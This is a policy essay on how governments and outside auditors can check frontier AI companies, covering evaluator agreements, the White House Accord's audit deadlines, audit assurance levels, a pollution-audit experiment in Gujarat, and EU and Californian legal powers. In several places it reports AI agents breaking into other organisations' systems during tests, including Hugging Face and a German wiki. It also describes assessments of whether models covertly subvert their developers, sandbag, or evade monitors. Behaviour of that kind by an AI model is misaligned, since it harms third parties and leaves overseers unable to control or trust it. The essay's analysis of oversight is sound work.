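Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. Anthropic was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face, the platform that OpenAI's agents had broken into in July. Anthropic says that evaluators need expertise and independence, and shouldn't own shares in the company they are assessing. Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators also need tests that others can repeat. METR's assessment is unlikely to meet that standard, because outsiders can't repeat an analysis of data they can't see.

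### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The table compares the September pledges with what followed at Anthropic and with three of OpenAI's agreements, using the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

| Arrangement | Scope | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's and Altman's pledges, September | Safety practices, incidents, and the alignment of both models and training | Ongoing and similar to an employee's |
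| Anthropic and METR, from October | Assessing the risks from Anthropic's models | Six people, with access close to that of the company's own risk team |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers |
| OpenAI and METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Samples of that run's intermediate models, transcripts and monitoring records |
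| OpenAI and Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training by studying what happens inside the model | Goodfire's researchers work inside OpenAI, using their own software |

OpenAI's assessors get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each assessment needs, which is less than Altman promised. An employee who notices something odd can look through another team's files or ask colleagues about it, but an assessor with a list of approved resources has to know what to ask for. While studying a single training run, for example, METR might never have come across the agents that took over a German wiki during a web research test. OpenAI did pick a sensible run to start with, and METR sets its own priorities within it. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents, and OpenAI and METR have since agreed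 in principle on a second assessment, which would cover that monitoring.

Apollo's assessment is ambitious for such a short stay. It will examine four claims: that training didn't reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests and simulated attacks don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. These are much closer to the falsifiable claims that Cotra found missing. One confirmed case inside the company would disprove the third. The first will be harder to settle, because a reward that looks harmless can teach a model something nobody intended.

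Apollo will publish two reports on its methods, its conclusions and the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect the conclusions and what readers can make of them. This is a useful improvement, on paper, over an unlimited right to redact, but an unfavourable finding about a frontier model will nearly always involve something confidential. The rule's value therefore depends heavily on whether OpenAI applies it in good faith.

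Another, more restrictive term bars Apollo from publishing information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. This protects OpenAI from gossip and honest mistakes, but employees often know things that were never written down, such as who saw a warning and decided to ignore it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Readers could then ask OpenAI about the gap.

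Goodfire's work is the least like a check on OpenAI. Its findings are meant mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make training safer, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and mentions a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before Goodfire turned it down. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it would do little to help a government verify OpenAI's claims.

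Mowshowitz considers the assessors credible and their projects valuable. He thinks OpenAI acted voluntarily, but that the agreements don't fulfil Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented them as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord and didn't mention the pledge. Some former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. OpenAI calls this a first phase, so it may widen the access later.

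### What a government receives

Published accounts of METR's assessment don't mention a separate version for government officials. Unless officials arranged privately to see more, they received the same redacted text as everyone else.

That text is still useful. Before November, a government that wanted to know how fast Anthropic was moving had little except the company's own statements, including the sentence about a factor of 2. It now has an estimate from people who saw the internal data, and a list of ways they might be wrong. METR's table of redactions also shows what evidence exists, so officials can request specific items, such as the forecasts that METR saw in October. Such requests are harder to answer badly than a request for "everything relevant to safety". The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz agrees that Congress should want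 to see the full report.

The information arrives late, however. METR's review of the August risk report covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July, and METR published it 16 weeks after that date. If Anthropic was working at twice its old pace, it made as much progress in those weeks as it used to make in more than seven months. By early November, when officials learned that the July models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold, Anthropic already had newer and more capable ones.

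METR says it works with the UK's AI Security Institute, gives technical help to the EU AI Office, and belongs to a NIST consortium and a California task force on cybersecurity. Officials can learn a lot from METR about how to run an assessment and which questions to ask. But this work doesn't entitle them to Anthropic's data, and companies would soon stop inviting METR in if it shared what they had told it to keep private.

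An agreement between a company and an evaluator could include the government from the start. The evaluator could write one report for the public and a fuller one for a named agency. Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions would hardly apply to the fuller report, as long as the agency could keep it safe. Security is a fair concern, since METR had two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of an access key for public models, although it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. Officials could reduce the risk by reading the fuller report at the company's offices and taking away only their conclusions.

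Governments would also need to hear about urgent findings before a report is ready. Amodei's pledge makes embedded evaluators responsible for reporting incidents, but doesn't specify to whom. If they report to the company's management, a government may learn of the next break-in no sooner than it did in July. The agreement could name an agency and a deadline, and let the evaluator contact that agency without asking the company first.

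## Auditors and who chooses and pays them

Six American companies have promised to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026. An external auditor judges a company's claims and practices against stated criteria, so that customers, investors and officials can use the verdict without seeing the evidence themselves. They have little reason to trust that verdict if the auditor saw only what the company wanted to show, or would lose the next contract by giving an unwelcome answer.

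### What the White House Accord requires

The promise comes from the White House Accord, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed with President Trump on 29 September. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* lists the accord's four layers: controls on frontier models, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the companies joined voluntarily. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

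At first the accord had no dates. The administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, adopted its charter in October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on a schedule. The table follows the White House statement as given in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

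| What each company has promised | By when |
|---|---|
| Set up a team of its own to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Make public a plan, with dates, for its technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt its own minimum standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene an independent committee of the board to check that the company is complying | 31 January 2027 |

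A company can meet the second commitment by signing a contract. Stan points out that the schedule sets no date for the auditors to finish. It also sets no audit criteria, no minimum level of access, and no rule about who receives the findings or what a company must do if they are bad. A company could hire a firm on 30 December, receive a damning report two years later, show it to nobody outside, and still have met its auditing deadline. Faisal (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that the companies face no penalty even for missing the dates.

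The companies may fill some of these gaps in their contracts. The White House may also fill some, since it was considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

The order of the deadlines creates another problem. Each company must hire its auditor a month before it must have minimum standards for its controls, and it writes those standards itself. An auditor hired this early could warn the company that its draft is too weak, but an auditor who helps write the standards will later be judging their own work. If the standards are easy, the auditor may truthfully report that the company met them all. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to judge companies against the law and the industry's best practice as well as the companies' own policies.

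### How much an audit can establish

An "audit" can be three weeks of testing through a programming interface or several years of access to everything a company does. To show the difference, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which grade how much confidence an audit justifies. The last column of the table gives their estimates from January 2026.

| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | Readiness |
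|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of a model, with the option of switching off filters; some private documents about that system | Private tests for dangerous capabilities; brief attempts to defeat safeguards; interviews about who is in charge | Achievable now |
| 2. Moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to the main systems; samples of training logs; computing records; past incidents; staff from several departments | Repeating some of the company's own tests; longer attacks; checks for sandbagging and for whether the tested model is the one in use | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
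| 3. High | Several years | White-box access to all models; authority to examine any system or decision | Continuous automated monitoring; review of major decisions as the company makes them | Possibly early 2027, if large investments began soon |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, weights, training data and physical sites | Several independent teams; unannounced inspections; tests of the hardware; rewards for whistleblowers | Possibly late 2027, on the same condition |

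First-level auditors take most of what the company tells them at face value, but they can find an obvious danger or a glaring gap between a policy and its supporting documents. Second-level auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, so they can catch sloppy work and cherry-picked results, but they still assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. A third-level audit should expose most concealment. The fourth level is meant to work even if the company is determined to cheat, and the proposal compares it with verifying compliance with an arms control treaty.

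Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a minimum for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They estimate, very roughly, that a first-level audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a second-level one $1 million or more. The top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. Second-level audits of all six signatories might therefore cost $6 million or somewhat more. That would be much of CAISSI's $10 million budget but a minor expense for the companies.

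The accord's schedule doesn't require more than a first-level audit, and a hurried audit might not reach even that level. If a company hires its auditor on the last permitted day, the auditor will have a month before the board committee is supposed to meet, which is enough time for a short first-level assessment but not for a second-level one. Later audits could go deeper if the contracts allow it. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and interviewed staff, as in a second-level audit, but it didn't test the unreleased models itself.

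The auditor's scope matters as much as the level. The accord's internal teams will monitor "model safety", and if the auditors look only at models, they could miss much of the danger. Brundage and colleagues describe an error they call "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor correctly finds that a company's best-known product is well controlled but overlooks something riskier elsewhere in the company. An auditor who tested only Anthropic's public service in early 2026 could have found its weapons filters working, even though the filters were off for about 50,000 contractors.

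### Why the choice of auditor matters

A company that selects and pays its auditor can replace one who is too strict. Auditors know that a reputation for being easy to deal with will bring them more work than a reputation for causing trouble, so they have a reason to be lenient even if nobody offers a bribe or falsifies a document. An honest firm may still survive in such a market, but a lenient firm has an advantage.

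Paying the same fee whatever the auditor finds only partly solves this, because the auditor may still hope to be hired next year. The problem gets worse if the company also buys other services from the same firm. The best-known case is Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal. It paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Brundage and colleagues note that, because of the consulting, Arthur Andersen was auditing work it had helped to design.

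Other professions watch for clients that provide too much of an auditor's income, typically more than 10% or 15%. AI auditors would find this limit hard to meet. A firm whose income came equally from the accord's six signatories would get about 17% from each. It would have to find other clients, or the profession would have to accept a higher limit.

### The Gujarat experiment

Economists have tested what happens when companies can no longer choose their auditor or set the auditor's pay. Since 1996, Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has required heavily polluting plants to submit yearly audits of their air and water pollution. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that before the study, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the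 system produced unreliable information.

Gujarat had many of the safeguards that people now propose for AI. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could decertify any that filed false reports. No team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Even so, plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit (then roughly $480), while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

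The researchers worked with the regulator and 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They put about half of the plants, chosen at random, under a new system with four parts:

- A random draw decided which auditor each plant had to use.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
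- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the re-checks earned more. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half 52,500.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. About 29% of the audit readings there had falsely shown a plant to be within the legal limit. For airborne particles, auditors had reported 7% of readings above the limit, but the colleges found 59% above it. Auditors had reported readings just below the limit for most plants, so the plants passed without looking suspiciously clean.

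Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and Duflo and colleagues still found the improvement when they compared each firm's reports under the two systems. This suggests that the old rules had been producing the dishonesty, since the same firms reported more truthfully under different incentives. Some false reporting remained, though. Auditors still placed 39% of their particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the re-checks.

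Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), mostly because the dirtiest plants cut their emissions. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the research network that ran the study, gives the fall as 28%.

The experiment can't show which of the four parts had the largest effect, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. If the fee is too low, even an assigned auditor will skip the measurements. A well-paid auditor whom nobody checks can keep the fee and also take a side payment from the plant. And re-checks have less effect while a reputation for leniency still brings in business.

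Gujarat later kept only some parts of the system. In 2015 it adopted random assignment and fixed fees across the state, using software to match auditors with plants. But by 2019 officials were still reviewing audit reports themselves instead of sending experts to repeat the measurements on site, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from 3ie, which funds studies of development policy. Nobody knows how much of the 80% improvement remains without these re-checks. 3ie suggests the reason for leaving them out may have been a lack of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors. Two other Indian states considered the system and didn't adopt it.

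The experiment would be hard to copy for AI. Gujarat had a legal limit for each pollutant and instruments to measure it, so two competent people who sampled the same chimney should have got similar numbers. There is no legal limit for how likely a model is to deceive its users, and no agreed way to measure it. Two honest AI auditors could therefore reach different conclusions from the same evidence, and paying them more for agreeing might only teach them to copy each other. Re-checks would work better for narrower claims, such as how many requests a filter blocked or what share of computing power went to safety research.

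There are also far fewer AI companies. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and dozens of audit firms, so a random draw could easily match them. The accord covers six companies, and only a handful of organisations could audit them properly.

The other difference is enforcement. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the plants, so plants had a reason to pollute less if a truthful report could hurt them. Under the accord, no penalty follows from a truthful report, so better auditors could only expose a problem and hope that somebody acts on it.

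### When a company certifies itself

Aviation has strong enforcement, but the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allowed Boeing employees to certify parts of new aircraft on its behalf. According to Brundage and colleagues, the FAA expanded this practice until Boeing was certifying 96% of the parts of the 737 MAX. In internal surveys, 39% of staff perceived "undue pressure" from management, and 29% feared consequences if they reported safety concerns. Managers often overruled technical experts who objected. Two 737 MAXs crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In 2020 Congress limited self-certification of safety-critical systems and strengthened protection for whistleblowers.

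Boeing's certifiers were company employees, so they resemble the accord's internal monitoring teams more than its external auditors. An employee on such a team may have to tell a manager that a model everyone has worked on for months isn't ready. Unless the team can appeal to someone above that manager, the company may release the model despite a problem the team knows about. The accord's board committee could help if it hears from the team and the auditor directly, without executives present.

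The accord gives the government no power to approve a model, and in that respect it is weaker than the system that failed at Boeing. An airline can't fly a new type of passenger aircraft until the regulator has approved it, so the FAA had delegated to Boeing a legal power that Congress could later restrict.

The comparison is also imperfect because an aircraft's design changes slowly after certification, whereas a company may change an AI model or its filters within weeks. And crashes are impossible to hide, so the public learned that the certification had failed. When OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki, the public found out only because outside researchers went looking.

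### Ways to make auditors more independent

Legislators and researchers have proposed several remedies, most of which leave the company with some power over its auditor.

The mildest option is a register of auditors. AB 1405, a California bill introduced in 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol with the state before doing certain audits, and would give people a way to report misconduct. Customers could then see which auditors were registered and which had been reported for misconduct. But Gujarat certified its auditors and threatened to decertify them, and they still filed false reports. A register would do little unless somebody regularly checked the auditors' work.

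SB 813, another California bill from 2025, would give companies a reason to want an audit. In its original form, the state would approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and a certified developer would get some protection in lawsuits over harm its models caused. Companies might look for the most lenient approved body to get this protection. Brundage and colleagues warn that giving companies broad legal protection in return for shallow audits by unqualified people would leave almost everyone worse off. The state could make it harder to seek out a lenient auditor by choosing which approved body certifies each company.

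Accreditation would be stricter than a register if it came with inspections. Brundage and colleagues want training and graded qualifications for AI auditors, including specialist certificates in subjects such as biosecurity. They also propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the United States created after the Enron scandal to inspect the firms that audit public companies. The AI body would set standards that a government approves, and could fine auditors or withdraw their credentials. Its inspectors might also have a second firm repeat an audit with the same access, much as the engineering colleges repeated readings in Gujarat.

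The PCAOB's record is a reason for caution, because its inspectors have repeatedly criticised auditors for careless work and for ticking boxes while missing larger problems. American companies still pay their auditors. Three former heads of the US securities regulator wanted the law to make companies change auditors periodically, but Congress left that out. As of 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed outside auditors' incentives.

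With pooled fees, every developer would pay into a fund that a regulator or an independent body would use to pay auditors. If the same body also chose the auditors, a company could no longer reward or punish them. Brundage and colleagues discuss a similar idea in which insurers hire the auditors, since an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk. But some insurers are trying to exclude harm from AI from their policies, and insurance is better suited to ordinary business losses than to catastrophes. Brundage and colleagues don't endorse any one way of paying auditors, because there is little evidence beyond that from Gujarat. They call for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026, which is also the deadline for the six companies to hire auditors themselves.

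Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry standards body modelled on financial self-regulation in the United States. There, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) writes and enforces rules for firms that trade securities for the public. Its members fund it, so it can offer better salaries than a government agency and hire people who understand the business. Members have less control over it because firms that deal with the public generally have to join and a government regulator supervises it. A voluntary AI body without such a supervisor could have the same conflict of interest as a single auditor, because the companies it disciplined could stop paying and leave.

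| Remedy | What it would change | What it would leave unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Register of auditors (AB 1405) | Makes auditors and complaints about them easier to trace | The company still chooses and pays |
| State-approved certifiers (SB 813, original form) | Gives companies a legal reason to seek certification | Certifiers may compete to be lenient |
| Accreditation with inspections | Gives auditors a reason to fear being caught | The auditor still depends on the client for income |
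| Pooled fees and independent assignment | Removes the company's control over the auditor's income | Needs enough qualified auditors, and companies that will let them in |
| Industry standards body | Pays for expertise and common rules | May serve its members unless a government supervises it |

Paying auditors from pooled fees and assigning them independently has the best evidence behind it, provided that somebody also re-checks their work. Random assignment would make little sense with so few auditors, and could send a cybersecurity firm to judge the risk of biological weapons. It would be more workable for an independent body to choose among the qualified firms and let the company object only on stated grounds, such as a conflict of interest.

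### Too few auditors

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that a few hundred people worked full time on independent safety testing of frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 staff and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. An audit of a whole company needs people who understand AI testing, computer security and corporate governance, and sometimes biology or chemistry. The six signatories all have to hire an auditor in the same month.

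Anthropic and OpenAI have both used METR. If most companies use the same few organisations, a mistake in one auditor's methods could affect results across the industry. One advantage of having so few auditors is that companies would find it harder to replace a strict one. But an overworked auditor may do a quick, shallow audit even if the company didn't ask for one.

Large accounting and consulting firms know how to run an audit and could supply staff quickly, but they have less experience testing AI and may also be selling consulting to the companies they audit. Brundage and colleagues suggest that one lead auditor should take responsibility for the result and bring in specialists as subcontractors. University researchers could do some of the technical work. So could former employees of AI companies, but many of them own shares in their old employers. The proposal would bar anyone who owns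 shares in a company from leading its audit and would require others on the team to disclose theirs.

The risk of a lawsuit could also keep people out of the profession. An auditor whose honest report lowers a company's share price could face a claim far larger than its fee. Legal protection for auditors who work in good faith and follow accepted standards would help, as long as it doesn't leave the victims of an accident with nobody to sue.

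Demand for testing can eventually create a supply of testers. Independent laboratories now test tens of thousands of kinds of consumer product, often because regulators or retailers insist on it, but those laboratories and their standards took decades to develop. If governments demand more AI audits than competent people can carry out, they are likely to get many bad ones.

### Letting auditors see secrets

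Companies have sound reasons to worry about admitting auditors. Model weights could be stolen, an auditor who worked for two rivals might unintentionally carry a useful idea from one to the other, and export controls may prevent foreign auditors from seeing some material. But keeping outsiders away doesn't guarantee that a company's secrets are safe. Brundage and colleagues mention that at least two frontier companies have already had research secrets stolen.

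Other industries routinely handle similar problems. Before one company buys another, for example, a "clean team" may study confidential information but stay out of decisions where that information could give someone an unfair advantage. AI auditors could work at the company's offices on monitored computers, with only one or two of them seeing the most sensitive material. If some information is too sensitive even for them, an AI system could analyze it and give the auditors a summary, though they would have to trust the system. Anthropic and UK AISI have helped to test secure hardware that hides a company's model from the evaluator and the evaluator's questions from the company, but so far only on small systems that the public doesn't use.

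The auditors need protection too. The company should have to agree not to look at, keep or train on their tests without permission.

Even with these protections, a company could use secrecy as an excuse to hide an embarrassing fact. Financial auditors can count it against a client if the client refuses to show them something without a good reason. Brundage and colleagues would apply the same rule to AI and let an arbitrator settle disputes about what to redact. The board, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full report, and the public would get a summary that the auditor had confirmed was fair.

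The six companies could put these terms into the contracts they must sign by 31 December, without waiting for the accord to change. They could also publish the contracts with the commercial details removed, so officials could see what each auditor was allowed to examine. OpenAI has already published extracts from its agreements with outside testers.

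## What legal powers add to a company's offer

A company can write generous terms into an auditor's contract, but it can also decline to renew it. A law can let officials examine a model, demand documents, punish false answers and keep the model off the market, whether or not the company agrees. The European Commission has had all of these powers since 2 August 2026. California has a few of them, and members of Congress have proposed giving them to the US government.

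### What the European Commission can demand

The European Commission says it prefers to check compliance through technical talks with developers, and it keeps its formal powers for cases where those talks fall short.

*Article 91* of the EU AI Act lets the Commission demand the documents a developer must keep under the act, and any other information it needs to judge whether the developer is complying. The company is responsible for wrong, incomplete or misleading answers, even if its lawyers supply them. In February, Anthropic's published list of people exempt from its weapons filters left out about 50,000 contractors. The Commission couldn't impose fines then, but it could now fine a company that negligently gave a similarly incomplete list in reply to a formal request.

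*Article 92* lets the EU AI Office evaluate a model when documents aren't enough to establish whether its developer is complying, or when the office is investigating a systemic risk. A panel of 60 independent experts can prompt such an investigation by sending the office a formal alert, and on 9 October the panel held a special meeting about models escaping control, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page.

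The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) says evaluators can get as much access as the developer's own employees, including to the weights and the machines that run the model. The developer must not impose technical limits that seriously hinder the evaluation. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging of the evaluators' activity, so they could work on the company's machines without revealing their tests to it. OpenAI's invited assessors, by contrast, get "some of the same internal resources" as its researchers.

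The Commission can appoint outside experts to do this work, but it must consider whether they have had contracts with any AI developer during at least the previous year. Few organisations have as much experience as METR and Apollo Research, but both have agreements with OpenAI. Those agreements wouldn't automatically disqualify them.

If officials find a problem, *Article 93* lets the Commission tell a developer to comply with the law, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. When a company offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before it opens a formal case if it has initial evidence that the developer broke the law.

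These powers are strongest over models that a company sells. If only the company's staff use a model, the government has no product to recall, and banning its sale would not change how it is used.

Under *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules, ignoring an order, refusing access or giving misleading information. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion. The Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission generally has five years to impose a fine, and this period restarts each time it takes a step in its investigation, up to a limit of ten years (not counting time spent in court). A company that hides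 something in 2026 could therefore still be fined if an employee reveals it in 2030.

### The first inquiries

In October the AI Office sent formal requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' break-ins. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the office judged insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said the office's first requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

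The office could demand better evidence under threat of a fine. When Anthropic dropped METR's planned check of its computing power, METR could only report this to readers.

However, the Commission has been slow. Bloomberg's sources say it may open formal investigations in December or January, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. A spokesperson said the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies almost five months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

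Any fine under the AI Act is probably a long way off. Christoph (2026) compares the Act with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The Commission opened a case against X within months of that law taking effect for the largest platforms, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. Christoph argues that platforms still took the law more seriously once they saw the Commission using its powers.

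### Whether the law covers a test

OpenAI and Anthropic may be able to argue that the act didn't apply to the break-ins. Apollo Research quotes the act as excluding "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. This includes testing a future product, according to one of the act's recitals (the explanatory passages before its articles), reproduced by the Future of Life Institute. Both companies' agents were taking part in tests when they broke into other organisations' systems.

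Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. A developer must assess and reduce the systemic risks of the models it sells, and a company that tests one of these models recklessly may be doing that badly. But this argument is weaker for the OpenAI model that did most of the hacking, because it was a research prototype that the company never intended to release.

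Another possible answer is that the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, as *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* explains. The break-in at Hugging Face did happen in the real world, but it was accidental, and the act uses "testing in real-world conditions" for planned trials outside the laboratory, with human participants and the authorities' prior approval.

Apollo Research argues more broadly that the act can apply once a company releases an AI system internally, or once people in the EU use the system's output. If engineers already use a model to write the company's software, the company has arguably put it into service. That would be harder to argue for a model used only in experiments.

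The exemption therefore probably covers a prototype that nobody uses outside tests, but not a model that the company already sells. Models that staff use for everyday work fall between these cases, and they may be the ones governments most need to know about. The companies could also point out that the break-ins happened before 2 August, when the Commission's power to impose fines began, although the duties had applied to new models for a year.

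A broad exemption would give companies a legal reason to keep their most dangerous models in-house, while a very narrow one could burden university laboratories and small companies with rules designed for products. Lawmakers could avoid both problems by ending the exemption when a test affects somebody else's system without permission, which ordinary research rarely does.

### California's version of "trust but verify"

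Only California's attorney general can sue under SB 53. A large developer can owe up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. Violations include failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident, making a false statement the law forbids, and failing to follow the company's own safety framework.

These penalties are small for companies of this size. Suppose a developer with a turnover of $50 billion is considering hiding a bad test result and thinks there is a 5% chance that officials will find out. The expected cost of hiding it would be $50,000 under a single maximum SB 53 fine and $75 million at the EU's maximum rate. The developer might worry more about its reputation than about either fine, but the SB 53 fine would add very little deterrence.

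Ziosi and colleagues defend the approach behind SB 53, which they call "trust but verify", as a response to a dilemma. If a state regulates AI too early, it may be stuck with bad rules, but if it waits, people may get hurt. The evidence that companies disclose under the law should help lawmakers write better rules later. They think California still needs stronger outside evaluation, enough information about serious incidents, and a plan for AI that fully automates AI research.

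The "verify" half is currently weaker. SB 53 gives officials no right to test a company's models or inspect its systems. They can compare the company's documents with each other, listen to whistleblowers, or use the general powers of the attorney general, as California did when it subpoenaed OpenAI.

Some contributors to the Carnegie report have since joined companies that the law regulates. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of its writers, is now at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, one of its advisers, is now at OpenAI. Another writer, Michael Chen, has joined the California office that receives developers' reports. The report discloses these moves and notes that all three finished their work on it first. A fourth contributor, Conrad Stosz, works at Transluce, one of OpenAI's four outside assessors. These ties don't make the report's argument wrong, but few people understand both the technology and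 the law, and many of them will at some point work, or hope to work, for a company they have helped to regulate.

The table compares what officials can do under a typical voluntary arrangement and under the two laws.

| What officials want | Voluntary arrangement | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to a model | If the company agrees | On demand, up to an employee's level of access | No right of access |
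| Documents | What the company offers | Anything needed to judge compliance | Set reports and summaries; more through a subpoena |
| Truthful answers | The company's reputation is at stake | Fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation |
| A way to stop a model | The company decides | Officials can restrict, withdraw or recall it | None |

### Three proposals in Congress

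Three major proposals from members of Congress would give federal officials more power than California has, though none is law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | What it would add | Main weakness |
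|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised by Representative Lori Trahan | A federal regulator that can evaluate models and block dangerous ones | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Government approval before an advanced model's release | A company may never release its most capable model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside companies; liability for a model's unintended actions; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Most measures would take 18 months to start |

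The FRONTIER Act has changed considerably since Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it in July. That version would have required large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that praised the bill, explained that it would also have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures. The bill grew out of a longer draft, the Great American AI Act. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called that draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws. Trahan's revision answers that objection, but without binding standards, companies may not know in advance what would lead the regulator to block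 a model.

The SAFE AI Act would give the government the most access. Its resident evaluators would work for the government, so Dario Amodei's comparison to bank supervisors would fit them much better than it fits the invited evaluators he was describing.

Under the MONITOR Act, a developer would have to wait for officials' approval before releasing a model, whereas a power of recall requires officials to find a problem while customers are already using it. Requiring approval is safer if the officials are competent and have enough time, but an overworked agency might hold up harmless models or approve everything. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on another plan for pre-release checks, warns that such a requirement would be effective only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up. It adds that, with only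 about five frontier labs, government-run assessments could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. This suits a case like the attack on Hugging Face, where nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to break in. But victims can sue only if they know what happened, and neither of the two organisations Anthropic first managed to reach had noticed that Anthropic's models had broken in. A company also can't pay in full for a catastrophe that costs more than its assets. Liability gives developers a reason to be careful, but officials would still need to inspect the company itself.

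### The case for letting companies lead

Companies know their models best, and they can act on what they learn within hours. Anthropic found three break-ins by the second day of searching its records, while the Commission took until October to send its formal requests. Laws also become outdated, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 already fell below SB 53's computing-power threshold. Capitol Releases quotes Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that supports independent verifiers, as saying that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work".

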